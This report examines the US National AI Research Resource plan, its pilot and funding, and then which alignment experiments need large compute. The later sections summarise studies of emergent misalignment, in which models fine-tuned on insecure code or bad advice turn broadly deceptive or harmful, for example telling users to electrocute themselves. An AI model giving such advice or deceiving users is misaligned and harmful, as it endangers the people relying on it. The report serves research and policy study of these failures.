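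Less than half of the $2.25 billion would have gone to buying machines. Agencies would fund a new group of providers every two years, at $750 million per group, and each provider would serve for six years. About 45% of each award would buy equipment and 55% would run it. Hardware would therefore get about $1 billion over six years if every provider supplied computing, and less in practice, because the same money also had to cover datasets, software and training materials. The Task Force capped each award at $200 million, so the largest machine would cost about $90 million to buy.

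The machine for training trillion-parameter models could be either an existing supercomputer or a new one. The specification is less demanding than it sounds, because the computation required also depends on the amount of training text. Suppose $90 million buys 2,250 H100 GPUs, at $40,000 each including a share of the servers and network, and each GPU sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second. That machine could train a trillion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3, in 23 days. Training it on 15 trillion tokens, close to what Apertus seems to have used, would take more than three years.

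The Task Force probably had the quicker kind of run in mind. It cited trillion-parameter models that Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced in 2021. Both needed little compute for their size because each piece of text passed through only part of the model.

AI safety gets little space in the plan. In both the summary and the conclusion, the Task Force put it last in a list of "critical areas" that the NAIRR could help, after auditing, testing and evaluation, trustworthy AI and bias mitigation. One of the plan's four goals was to "advance trustworthy AI", which could include alignment research but also covers privacy and civil rights, which have their own section. The Task Force was more specific about environmental research and wanted the operating entity to report what percentage of machine time went to it. An alignment group would have been eligible to apply,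 along with tens of thousands of other researchers, but the budget has no line for safety.

### How much computing the plan promised

The Task Force measured computing in node-hours, each an hour on a machine with four GPUs. It called for an initial 48 to 60 million node-hours a year, equivalent to 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs running continuously, or about as many as the Oak Ridge supercomputer Summit had. The node-hours would be enough for 50,000 people to use 1,000 each, or for 25,000 people plus up to 40 teams working at GPT-3's scale.

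In the second version, 23 to 35 million node-hours are left for the 40 teams, or 2.3 to 3.5 million GPU-hours each. Lambda's estimate for training GPT-3 on V100s falls within this range. Training the same model on A100s takes only about 836,000 GPU-hours, so each team could do three or four full runs. The Task Force did not name a GPU, so it either assumed older chips or allowed for failed runs and smaller experiments.

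The plan would have given an ordinary user 4,000 GPU-hours a year, enough to run eight GPUs for three weeks. A researcher can already get about that much from ACCESS, NSF's allocation program, by submitting a short overview. For small projects, the plan would mainly have extended this level of access to many more people.

The full goal was about three times as large, at 140 to 180 million node-hours a year for either 150,000 people, or 75,000 people plus up to 120 large teams. These node-hours convert to FLOP as follows.

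1. Four GPUs per node give 560 to 720 million GPU-hours.
2. At 3,600 seconds an hour, that is 2.0 to 2.6 trillion GPU-seconds.
3. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit formats used for training. Real training runs achieve much less. At 40% of the maximum, the share that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also assumes, an A100 does about 125 trillion.
4. The year's total is therefore 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

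The compute that the government hoped to give 150,000 researchers in a year would have been enough to train GPT-3 between 800 and 1,000 times. It is also about as much as a single company could have used on one frontier model in 2025. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, but xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s gives a rough idea. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second for three months, the cluster would do 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

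Newer chips would improve this comparison, but the budget limits how many the NAIRR could buy. With H100s, the same number of hours would yield 8 × 10²⁶ to 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each $750 million group of providers had to supply a third of the full capacity, or 21,000 to 27,000 GPUs, with at most $340 million for equipment. That comes to $12,000 to $16,000 per GPU, including its share of the server and network, which is a believable price for an A100 in 2022 but too low for an H100.

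The number of users also looks optimistic. To set the budget, the Task Force examined one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and concluded that 1,000 users needed about $53 million. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve 42,000 people, fewer than a third of the full goal of 150,000. Falling GPU prices, which the Task Force noted it had not allowed for, could close some of this gap.

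### The pilot's machines and users

The Task Force had suggested a stopgap pilot in which agencies would give researchers some time on existing machines. The pilot would wind down once the full NAIRR was working, in its second year. NSF launched a two-year pilot in January 2024, following an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked the order a year later, but the pilot continued, with no full NAIRR to replace it.

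In *The NAIRR Pilot* (2024), Miller and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated the pilot's computing capacity by adding up the theoretical speed of the hardware in its first six computing resources. The total was 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which they equated to about 5,000 H100s. For comparison, Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

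Summit accounted for 87.5% of the pilot's total, and Oak Ridge planned to retire it in October 2024, nine months after the pilot began. The other five resources together equal around 600 H100s by the same conversion, and their owners kept much of that capacity for other work. CSET noted that many of the machines were already nearly full and were shared with researchers in other fields. Summit was also hard to use because applicants needed a project large enough to occupy at least a fifth of it.

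By mid-2024, the pilot had allocated about 3.3 million hours, a mix of GPU-hours and node-hours. CSET estimated that this would provide 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if every chip ran at full speed, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. At the 40% utilization assumed above, it is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four GPT-3 training runs for all the projects combined. The Task Force's first-year target is equivalent to 8.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP on A100s, so the pilot had allocated between 1% and 2% of it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pilot, because it had been running for only about half a year and NSF later added resources that CSET did not count.

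The number of projects has grown quickly. Inside Higher Ed counted 77 in 2024, and NSF reported over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) gives about 900 after two and a half years, while NSF counts over 800 research projects for about the same period. If the average team has five people, 900 teams make 4,500 users, less than a tenth of the 50,000 that the Task Force wanted at the start. The estimate of 4,500 leaves out the thousands of students who used the pilot's resources only in class.

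### What the companies pledged

Companies and nonprofits supplied the rest of the pilot's resources. NSF lists 28 nongovernmental partners, many of which offered datasets, software or training. The main pledges of computing and model access were these:

| Partner | Pledge | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud, out of $30 million in total support | Pilot projects in general |
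| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits | Pilot projects in general; includes access to OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects on climate change |
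| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects | Building, training and deploying models |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours | Training one foundation model for science |

Another partner offered a million GPU-hours. On H100s sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second, that would be 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the total compute the pilot had allocated on the six public resources by mid-2024. The donations may therefore have mattered more than the supercomputers to researchers who wanted recent GPUs.

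OpenAI's $1 million pledge is the only one in the table that mentions safety, and it makes up about 2% of the $45 million in the four rows with a dollar value. IBM also offered datasets and benchmarks for evaluating safety and trust. Anthropic, whose founders started the company over concerns about AI safety, reserved its access for climate researchers. Alignment researchers could apply for Nvidia's or Microsoft's computing, but they would have to compete with every other field for it.

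NSF's list shows what the partners promised but not how much researchers used. The dollar values also depend on the prices each company sets for its own services. Even at those prices, the $44 million from Nvidia and Microsoft was a one-time contribution equal to about six weeks of the $375 million a year that the Task Force wanted for providers.

### The authorizing bill

The pilot stayed small largely because Congress had not funded the full plan. A federal program of this size usually needs an authorization act, which creates the program and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and then annual appropriations, which provide the money. The Task Force drafted an authorization for Congress, at $440 million a year from 2023 to 2028.

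Members of Congress introduced their own version, the CREATE AI Act, but it did not pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in March 2025. CRA, an association of computing researchers, describes the new bill as similar to the old one with a section added, in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). Heinrich, who had helped start the process in 2020, reintroduced the Senate version with Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Cory Booker, as ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reports.

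The House bill passed committee 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). That was three and a half years after the Task Force's report, and the full House still had to vote. The unanimous vote suggests that the idea is not very controversial, but funding is a harder problem. Even if the bill becomes law, appropriators will decide each year how much to give the NAIRR, and they cut NSF's budget by 8% in the year the pilot began. A spokeswoman for the Association of American Universities told Inside Higher Ed that NSF and other agencies would need "significantly more resources" to meet the pilot's goals.

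### The operations center

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a way to move the NAIRR forward without a new law. That September, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) cited the plan and invited proposals for a "lean and sustainable" center to run the NAIRR. Proposals were due in February 2026. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that the pilot had been due to end in January 2026, but NSF kept it going.

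On September 1, 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the operations center with Stanzione's center in Texas. The award is $35 million over five years. Bruch says the operations center's main jobs are to coordinate the providers, build a single national website, support and train users, and take over some of the pilot's functions.

None of the $35 million is for GPUs. NSF's call for proposals did not allow the center to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, or to run competitions for new computing resources. The award therefore corresponds to the operating entity in the Task Force's budget and includes nothing equivalent to the $2.25 billion for providers.

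| | Task Force plan | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for operations | About $60 million a year | $7 million a year |
| Money for machines, data and training materials | $375 million a year | None in the operations award |
| Source of computing | New and existing machines, chosen by competition | Machines funded through other programs, plus donations |
| Users | 50,000 people at first, 150,000 later | About 900 research teams and educators |

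The operations center also has a much smaller budget than the operating entity would have had. Its narrower job explains some of the difference, since a quarter of the Task Force's $60 million was for internal research and development. But the plan also set aside $10 million a year for the website and for connecting the providers, and another $15 million for training and user support, all of which the new center has to do on $7 million.

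NAIRR users may still get access to new machines by other routes. NSF is paying for a large computing facility in Texas under a separate program, and Stanzione says it will supply computing that these users need. That money is outside the $35 million, so the government spends more on academic AI computing than the award alone. But the NAIRR's capacity therefore depends on decisions by NSF programs that serve all of science and by companies that can stop donating.

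An alignment group might still benefit from the center. A single website with trained support staff would save a student some of the weeks it takes to learn an unfamiliar machine. If the group needs 500 GPUs for two months, the center can help it find a provider but has no GPUs of its own.

### Whether academics needed models more than machines

In 2022, while the Task Force was still at work, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that computing and data would not be enough. They predicted that companies would increasingly let outsiders use their best models only through APIs, partly to make money and partly to prevent misuse. A professor with plenty of GPUs would then still be unable to study the most important systems.

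They proposed that the NAIRR run a platform giving researchers access to finished models. The NAIRR would host some of these models, and their developers would host others. Researchers could use their computing budgets for either. The platform would support fine-tuning and interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally. To limit misuse, it would monitor what people did and require a separate application for the riskiest models.

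Anderljung and colleagues based much of their case for API access on cost. They cited an estimate that training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost $9 million to $17 million. They calculated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed about $24 of API use, and certainly less than $100. The United States had about 19,000 AI doctoral students, and the NAIRR could give each of them enough API access for five such studies for the price of training one large model.

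At $100 per study, OpenAI's later pledge of $1 million would pay for 10,000 studies. This is a convincing argument for research that consists of prompting a model and analyzing its answers, which includes much useful safety testing. But the bias study is close to the cheapest research anyone could do on a language model, and API credits do little for work on a model's internals. Anderljung and colleagues replied that APIs could be extended to let outsiders analyze a model remotely without giving them its parameters. They are right that this is technically possible, but the company has to agree to build the tools and let researchers use them.

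They recognized that persuading companies to take part would probably be the hardest step. They suggested paying developers, offering strong security, and appealing to companies that wanted independent researchers to confirm their safety claims. They also proposed starting with models that academics had trained themselves, which would be easier to obtain but much less capable. None of this would help if a company declined. The government could have made model access a condition of something companies wanted, such as federal contracts, but the three recommendations to the NAIRR relied on incentives.

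GovAI repeated the proposal in a formal comment to the Task Force and added that larger compute requests should face more review. It made a similar recommendation for Britain's national AI resource in 2023. The pilot then provided some of what GovAI had asked for, through the credits from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Each company donated separately on its own terms, and the pledges do not mention access to the models' internals. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) still recommended a structured access program with an independent body between researchers and companies.

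The prediction behind the proposal was partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models behind APIs, but Meta let researchers download its Llama models, which are among the pilot's resources. A lab that wants to examine a Llama model's internals and retrain it needs GPUs, as the Task Force had assumed.

### Whether public money would strengthen the cloud companies

Other critics objected to the plan itself. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and the Data & Society Research Institute sent the Task Force a joint submission, which AI Now's *Democratize AI?* (2021) summarizes. They argued that the government could not build enough of its own computing for years and would have to license it from the large technology companies. Public money meant to spread power over AI would then go to the firms that already held most of that power. The two institutes asked the Task Force to reconsider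 whether to invest in shared computing at all. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported this as a call to pause the project.

Moore, the Task Force member from Google Cloud, told FedScoop that none of the large AI companies thought a single firm should be the only provider. The Task Force's rules would have prevented that by requiring at least 18 providers once the NAIRR was fully running. But the critics' objection was about the industry as a whole, so five cloud companies sharing the contracts would worry them almost as much as one.

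Daniel Ho, Jennifer King and Russell Wald of Stanford gave a better reply in The Hill. They wanted the government to buy cloud credits for researchers in the short term while it built public computing for the long term. Researchers would get help immediately, and their dependence on the companies would shrink as the public machines arrived. This works only if the government builds those machines, which requires funding on a scale Congress has not yet provided for the NAIRR.

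So far, the pilot has not followed the critics' forecast. Little public money seems to have reached the cloud companies through it, since the six resources in CSET's estimate belonged to federal laboratories and academic computing centers, and Nvidia and Microsoft donated computing to the program. Sarah Myers West of AI Now was still skeptical in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). The critics' argument about dependence on these companies is stronger than their argument about subsidy. Donated computing probably made up a larger part of what the pilot could offer after Summit's retirement, and a student who learns on Azure credits has a reason to stay with Azure.

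The objection would have applied more to the full plan. Commercial clouds could have competed for the $375 million a year, the Task Force wanted a discounted contract with at least one of them from the start, and much of the money for public machines would have gone to Nvidia for chips. But without the plan, academics would still have depended on the same companies, renting GPUs from them with grant money at higher prices and with less bargaining power than a national program would have had.

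## Which alignment experiments need large amounts of compute

Most alignment experiments need far less compute than training a leading model does. A student can train a toy model on a gaming graphics card in half an hour, and a lab with one data-center GPU can fine-tune an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Cost becomes a serious obstacle when a university group wants to train a large model from scratch, build a full set of tools for examining a model's internals, or repeat a study many times on the largest open models. Outsiders can't run some experiments on the most capable models, whatever their budget, because the companies that own those models keep the parameters private.

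Alignment research falls into five groups by what it requires:

- Theory and toy models need mathematics and at most one small GPU.
- Questions put to a finished model through an API need credits but no GPUs.
- Inspection of a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, needs the parameters and enough memory to run the model.
- Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a finished model, which takes more memory.
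- Pre-training with changed data or objectives means building a new model for every condition in the experiment.

### Toy models and API queries

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines theory with small experiments. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into parts that a person might recognize as concepts. Each toy model took about 30 minutes to train and evaluate on one Nvidia 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Training an autoencoder for a real language model took a day on one A100, which would cost $48 at $2 an hour.

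API studies can be just as cheap, even when the model is huge. The $24 study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 needed no GPUs because OpenAI ran the model. Larger studies are still affordable, since a million 200-token responses cost $2,000 if the provider charges $10 per million tokens. Such studies can show that a model fails but can't trace the failure to anything inside the model.

### How much memory a large model needs

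Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it have to fit it into GPU memory. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and needs five 80 GB GPUs at two bytes per parameter. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, so, like training from scratch, it needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For GPT-3, that takes about 35 GPUs.

Two techniques reduce these numbers. The first, quantization, stores each parameter in fewer bits. With eight bits (one byte), it rounds each parameter to one of 256 levels, and with four bits to one of 16. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up 1 TB and needs 13 GPUs instead of 25. Rounding changes the model slightly, so researchers who study rare failures should check that the quantized version still produces them.

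Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. Suppose a weight matrix W in the model has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. LoRA replaces W with W + sBA, where B has 8,192 rows and 32 columns, A has 32 rows and 8,192 columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The inner dimension, 32 here, is called the rank. W has 67 million parameters, while A and B together have about 524,000, or 0.8% as many. Only A and B need the extra memory that training takes.

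The table shows the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs needed for models of different sizes. The LoRA columns are calculated assuming that the added parameters equal 1% of the model's parameters.

| Parameters | Run, 2 bytes | Run, 1 byte | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, model at 2 bytes | LoRA, model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 2 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| 175 billion | 5 | 3 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
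| 671 billion | 17 | 9 | 135 | 19 | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 25 | 13 | 200 | 27 | 9 |
| 2.8 trillion | 70 | 35 | 560 | 76 | 24 |

Real experiments need somewhat more memory, because the text being processed also takes up space. LoRA and quantization would still let a lab with eight A100s of this size fine-tune a model as large as GPT-3, which would otherwise require 35 GPUs from a campus cluster.

Open models have also grown, which cancels part of the gain. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Tunguz, an investor who charts the gap between open and closed models, lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters. Loading it at one byte per parameter takes 35 GPUs, the same number as fully fine-tuning GPT-3. A typical campus cluster has that many GPUs, though researchers could wait a long time to use them.

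### Inspecting activations

Some methods for studying a model's internals need little more compute than running it. In probing, a researcher records activations while the model processes different texts and trains a small classifier on them to detect, for example, whether a statement is true. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains language models to explain activations, tested its method on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each of which fits on one GPU.

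Sparse autoencoders can cost much more. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a collection of them that Google DeepMind trained for its open Gemma 2 models and released to the public. An autoencoder works in three steps:

1. It takes a list of activations, x, from one place in the model and computes a much longer list, f(x), in which most entries are zero.
2. It tries to rebuild x from f(x). Each nonzero entry contributes one fixed pattern of activations, multiplied by the size of the entry.
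3. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each nonzero entry.

The penalty forces the autoencoder to represent each x with only a few patterns. Researchers hope many of these patterns correspond to concepts people can understand, such as deception.

Each autoencoder covers only one place in the model. The two smaller Gemma models have 26 and 42 layers, and the team studied three places in each layer. Two sizes of autoencoder for each place gives 408 autoencoders, consistent with the team's count of more than 400. A single autoencoder takes fairly little compute to train. One with 131,000 entries processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU chips, so training it on eight billion tokens would have taken about a day.

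Producing the whole collection took more than 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. On GPUs that sustain 400 trillion FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour, that is about 44,000 GPU-hours, or $87,000. The real cost would be higher because the team used 32-bit precision, which is slower. The illustrative NSF grant, with $30,000 for computing, could pay for about a third of it at most. Two Accelerate allocations on DeltaAI come to 45,000 H100-hours, so national allocations could supply roughly the amount needed.

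Storage would be harder to find. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. The activations from one place in the nine-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes, roughly a thousand times the limit for a home directory on Delta. The team saved them because storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Training one autoencoder on the nine-billion-parameter model also required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the team built a system of servers that let several training jobs share each read.

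A university group can avoid most of the storage by generating activations as needed and discarding them after use, as *Llama Scope* (2024) did when it trained autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. The activations at one place in that model take up about 8,000 bytes per token, compared with two bytes for the text. But the language model then has to run again every time the researcher tries new settings.

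Training autoencoders on every layer of a language model is affordable when the model is small. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) trained four for each of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small. Each took 20 hours on one A100, so all 48 took 960 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,900 at $2 an hour.

Lieberum and colleagues say that the high cost of training a comprehensive set of autoencoders limits research outside industry. Their release, Gemma Scope, partly solves this, because anyone can download the autoencoders and study Gemma 2 without paying to train them. But each new model needs its own autoencoders. Even Google DeepMind covered only three of the 46 layers in its 27-billion-parameter model. An academic group that wanted full coverage of an open model with a trillion parameters would need far more compute than Gemma Scope used.

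### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers, such as telling users to electrocute themselves, to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

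The largest open model in which researchers have tested the effects of fine-tuning on insecure code has 671 billion parameters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studied GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two copies completed 240 neutral sentences. The secure-code copy was a control for harm that any fine-tuning would cause. Each run used LoRA with a rank of 32 on 5,400 examples.

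If each example had 500 tokens, a run on the largest model would take at most 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is about eight GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second. Real jobs are less efficient, but even 80 GPU-hours would cost only $160. Memory is the harder requirement, because storing the model and its LoRA parameters at two bytes per parameter takes at least 19 GPUs. Shared clusters suit such a job fairly well, since it occupies many GPUs but finishes quickly.

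Testing the models can take more compute than training them. Domingues and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, making 104 fine-tunes. They tested each with up to 3,202 prompts and generated ten responses to every open-ended one. A fine-tune could produce about 30,000 responses, and two other language models scored every response. They also had to test the control models.

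Academic groups often save compute by repeating experiments fewer times. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed per fine-tune and explain that more would have required substantially more GPU compute. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one for 70-billion-parameter models, "due to compute constraints".

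Results from a single random seed can be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds, and three of their 12 open models, including Llama-3.1-70B, became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. A study with a single seed could have reported either result for these three models. When a university group has enough compute to study a large model but not enough to repeat the experiment with more seeds, its evidence is therefore weaker.

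Reinforcement learning takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning on the same model because the model has to generate its own responses during training, one token at a time, and a grader has to score them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by a frontier laboratory, used a grader that rewarded bad advice and found that this also led to broad misalignment. A university group could try the same experiment on an eight-billion-parameter model, but running it on a large open model would need many GPUs for much longer than a short LoRA run.

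### Changing how a model is pre-trained

To learn how a finished model would have behaved with different training data, researchers need at least two models that differ only in their data or objective. Fine-tuning the finished model can't show this. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used models of about 124 million parameters to compare ordinary pre-training with several objectives that took human preferences into account from the start.

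Models that small are cheap to train, but the cost grows roughly with the square of the model's size, because larger models also need more text. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens of text per parameter. By this rule, a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 4,100 GPU-hours on the same assumed GPU, so training two for comparison costs $16,000. Training two 70-billion-parameter models costs $1.6 million, more than the largest standard NSF computing award.

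Even the smaller pair would be trained on much less text for their size than the models people use. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers have recently trained open models on about 20 times as much text per parameter as this rule suggests. Training the two seven-billion-parameter models at that ratio would cost about $330,000. The group could train on less text, but some readers would doubt that the result applied to current models.

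Using already trained models leaves gaps in the evidence. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the pre-training of the models they tested, so they couldn't rule out that some of their test questions were in the original training data.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

Early work on human feedback suggested that model size strongly affected results. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that simple interventions, such as a prompt describing a helpful assistant, worked better on larger models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer. It lowered small models' scores on many ability tests, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters kept or improved their scores. A lab with only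 small models could have wrongly concluded that making a model safer always makes it less capable.

A 52-billion-parameter model was out of reach for most academics in 2022, but it now fits on two 80 GB GPUs. The newer evidence on emergent misalignment covers a much wider range of model sizes and at first appears contradictory.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to becoming misaligned after training on insecure code. Only two of their 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and these had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, mostly because of the models above 200 billion parameters.

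Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and discrimination, before and after fine-tuning. The score below is the average increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Parameters | Increase in misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
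| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

The correlation between size and score in this table is practically zero (−0.06). Two of the most unusual scores may have other explanations. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment could be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and LoRA could adjust attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of a text, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Full fine-tuning, which takes more compute, might therefore have produced an effect that LoRA did not.

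The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models above 200 billion. They also agree about insecure code in smaller models. When Domingues and colleagues asked the eight questions from the original research, their models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero.

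The training data seems to matter as much as the size. After Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned their models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark. The models may partly have been repeating what they had learned, because the benchmark also asks about harm and safety. To guard against this, Domingues and colleagues left out test questions from the same subject as the training data, and most of their small models still became more misaligned. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

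Small models can show emergent misalignment, and academics can use them to study its causes and possible remedies. But results from small models are a poor predictor of how severe the misalignment will be in a large one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, every model was affected, but the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90. A group that tested only insecure code on eight-billion-parameter models would probably have concluded that the problem barely existed.

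The effect can also be hard to reproduce. *Activation Oracles* reports six fine-tunes of small models, only one of which became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Half of the training data was ordinary chat, which seems to have suppressed the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study of open models by Dickson that found rates well under 1% and no significant trend with model size.

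### Anthropic's case for frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. It accepts that small models might have been enough in other circumstances, but argues that large ones are different in kind and can change suddenly as they grow. It then adds four more specific points:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
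- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides for a judge.
- Researchers need to know how methods and failures change with size, since the aim is to make future models safe.
- If large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from large models.

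*The Checklist*, an essay about Anthropic's safety plans, says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. This argument is convenient for a company that also sells frontier models. Anthropic recognized the risk that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous systems.

The evidence on emergent misalignment supports the third point. Results from small models did not predict how training on insecure code would affect models above 200 billion parameters. But the most systematic study to show this came from a university and used mostly open models. The researchers needed large models for part of the study, but they didn't need to build one.

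The second point is weaker now because the size that counts as "large" has grown. The 52-billion-parameter models that Anthropic studied in 2022 would be mid-sized today, and a university lab can run and fine-tune open models several times that size. The first point is harder for academics to answer. If a failure appears only in the most capable current model, researchers without access to that model can't study the failure until someone releases a comparable one.

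Smaller models also have advantages: academics can run more repeats and controls, and can publish the models for others to check. Repeats and controls matter because emergent misalignment is sensitive to small details. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could become misaligned again and again. This does not prove that the earlier study had the same flaw, but it is a good reason to run many inexpensive checks before trusting the result of one expensive experiment.

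Whether an experiment needs a frontier model depends on the question. Researchers can study how fine-tuning spreads bad behavior, or whether an interpretability method works, on models they can afford. But they have to test a company's newest model to find out whether it deceives its users.

### Closed weights

An academic group with unlimited GPUs would still not have the parameters of GPT-4o or Claude, because it would lack permission from the companies that developed them.

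Some companies allow limited fine-tuning. The researcher uploads examples, the company trains its model on them, and the researcher gets API access to the result. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (June 2026), GPT-4.1 was the largest frontier model that outsiders could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. The study used a version dated April 2025, which was already more than a year old, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.5.

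These services also hide most of what happens during training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each open model every five steps and found that misalignment usually appeared late. If they stopped training just before it appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the task on average. OpenAI's service doesn't provide these intermediate versions, so for GPT-4o they instead reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. They expected that trying more settings could remove the rest.

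OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters in their correlation.

Closed weights hinder interpretability more than other alignment research. Researchers can't train a sparse autoencoder without a model's activations, and an ordinary API returns only text. Companies have trained autoencoders on their own models, but Lieberum and colleagues note that other researchers find it harder to build on work with proprietary models. Harvard's 384 H100s would be enough for many kinds of interpretability research on open models, but they can't give researchers access to a closed model's activations.

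Compute and permission can also limit the same project. Anyone may download a large open model such as Kimi K3, but a lab with two GPUs needs more hardware to load it. The lab would also need an agreement with the developer if the project involved a closed model.

### How far open models trailed in 2026

Closed weights matter less if researchers can soon get an equally capable open model. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index, which combines the results of many tests, the gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average delay of about three months.

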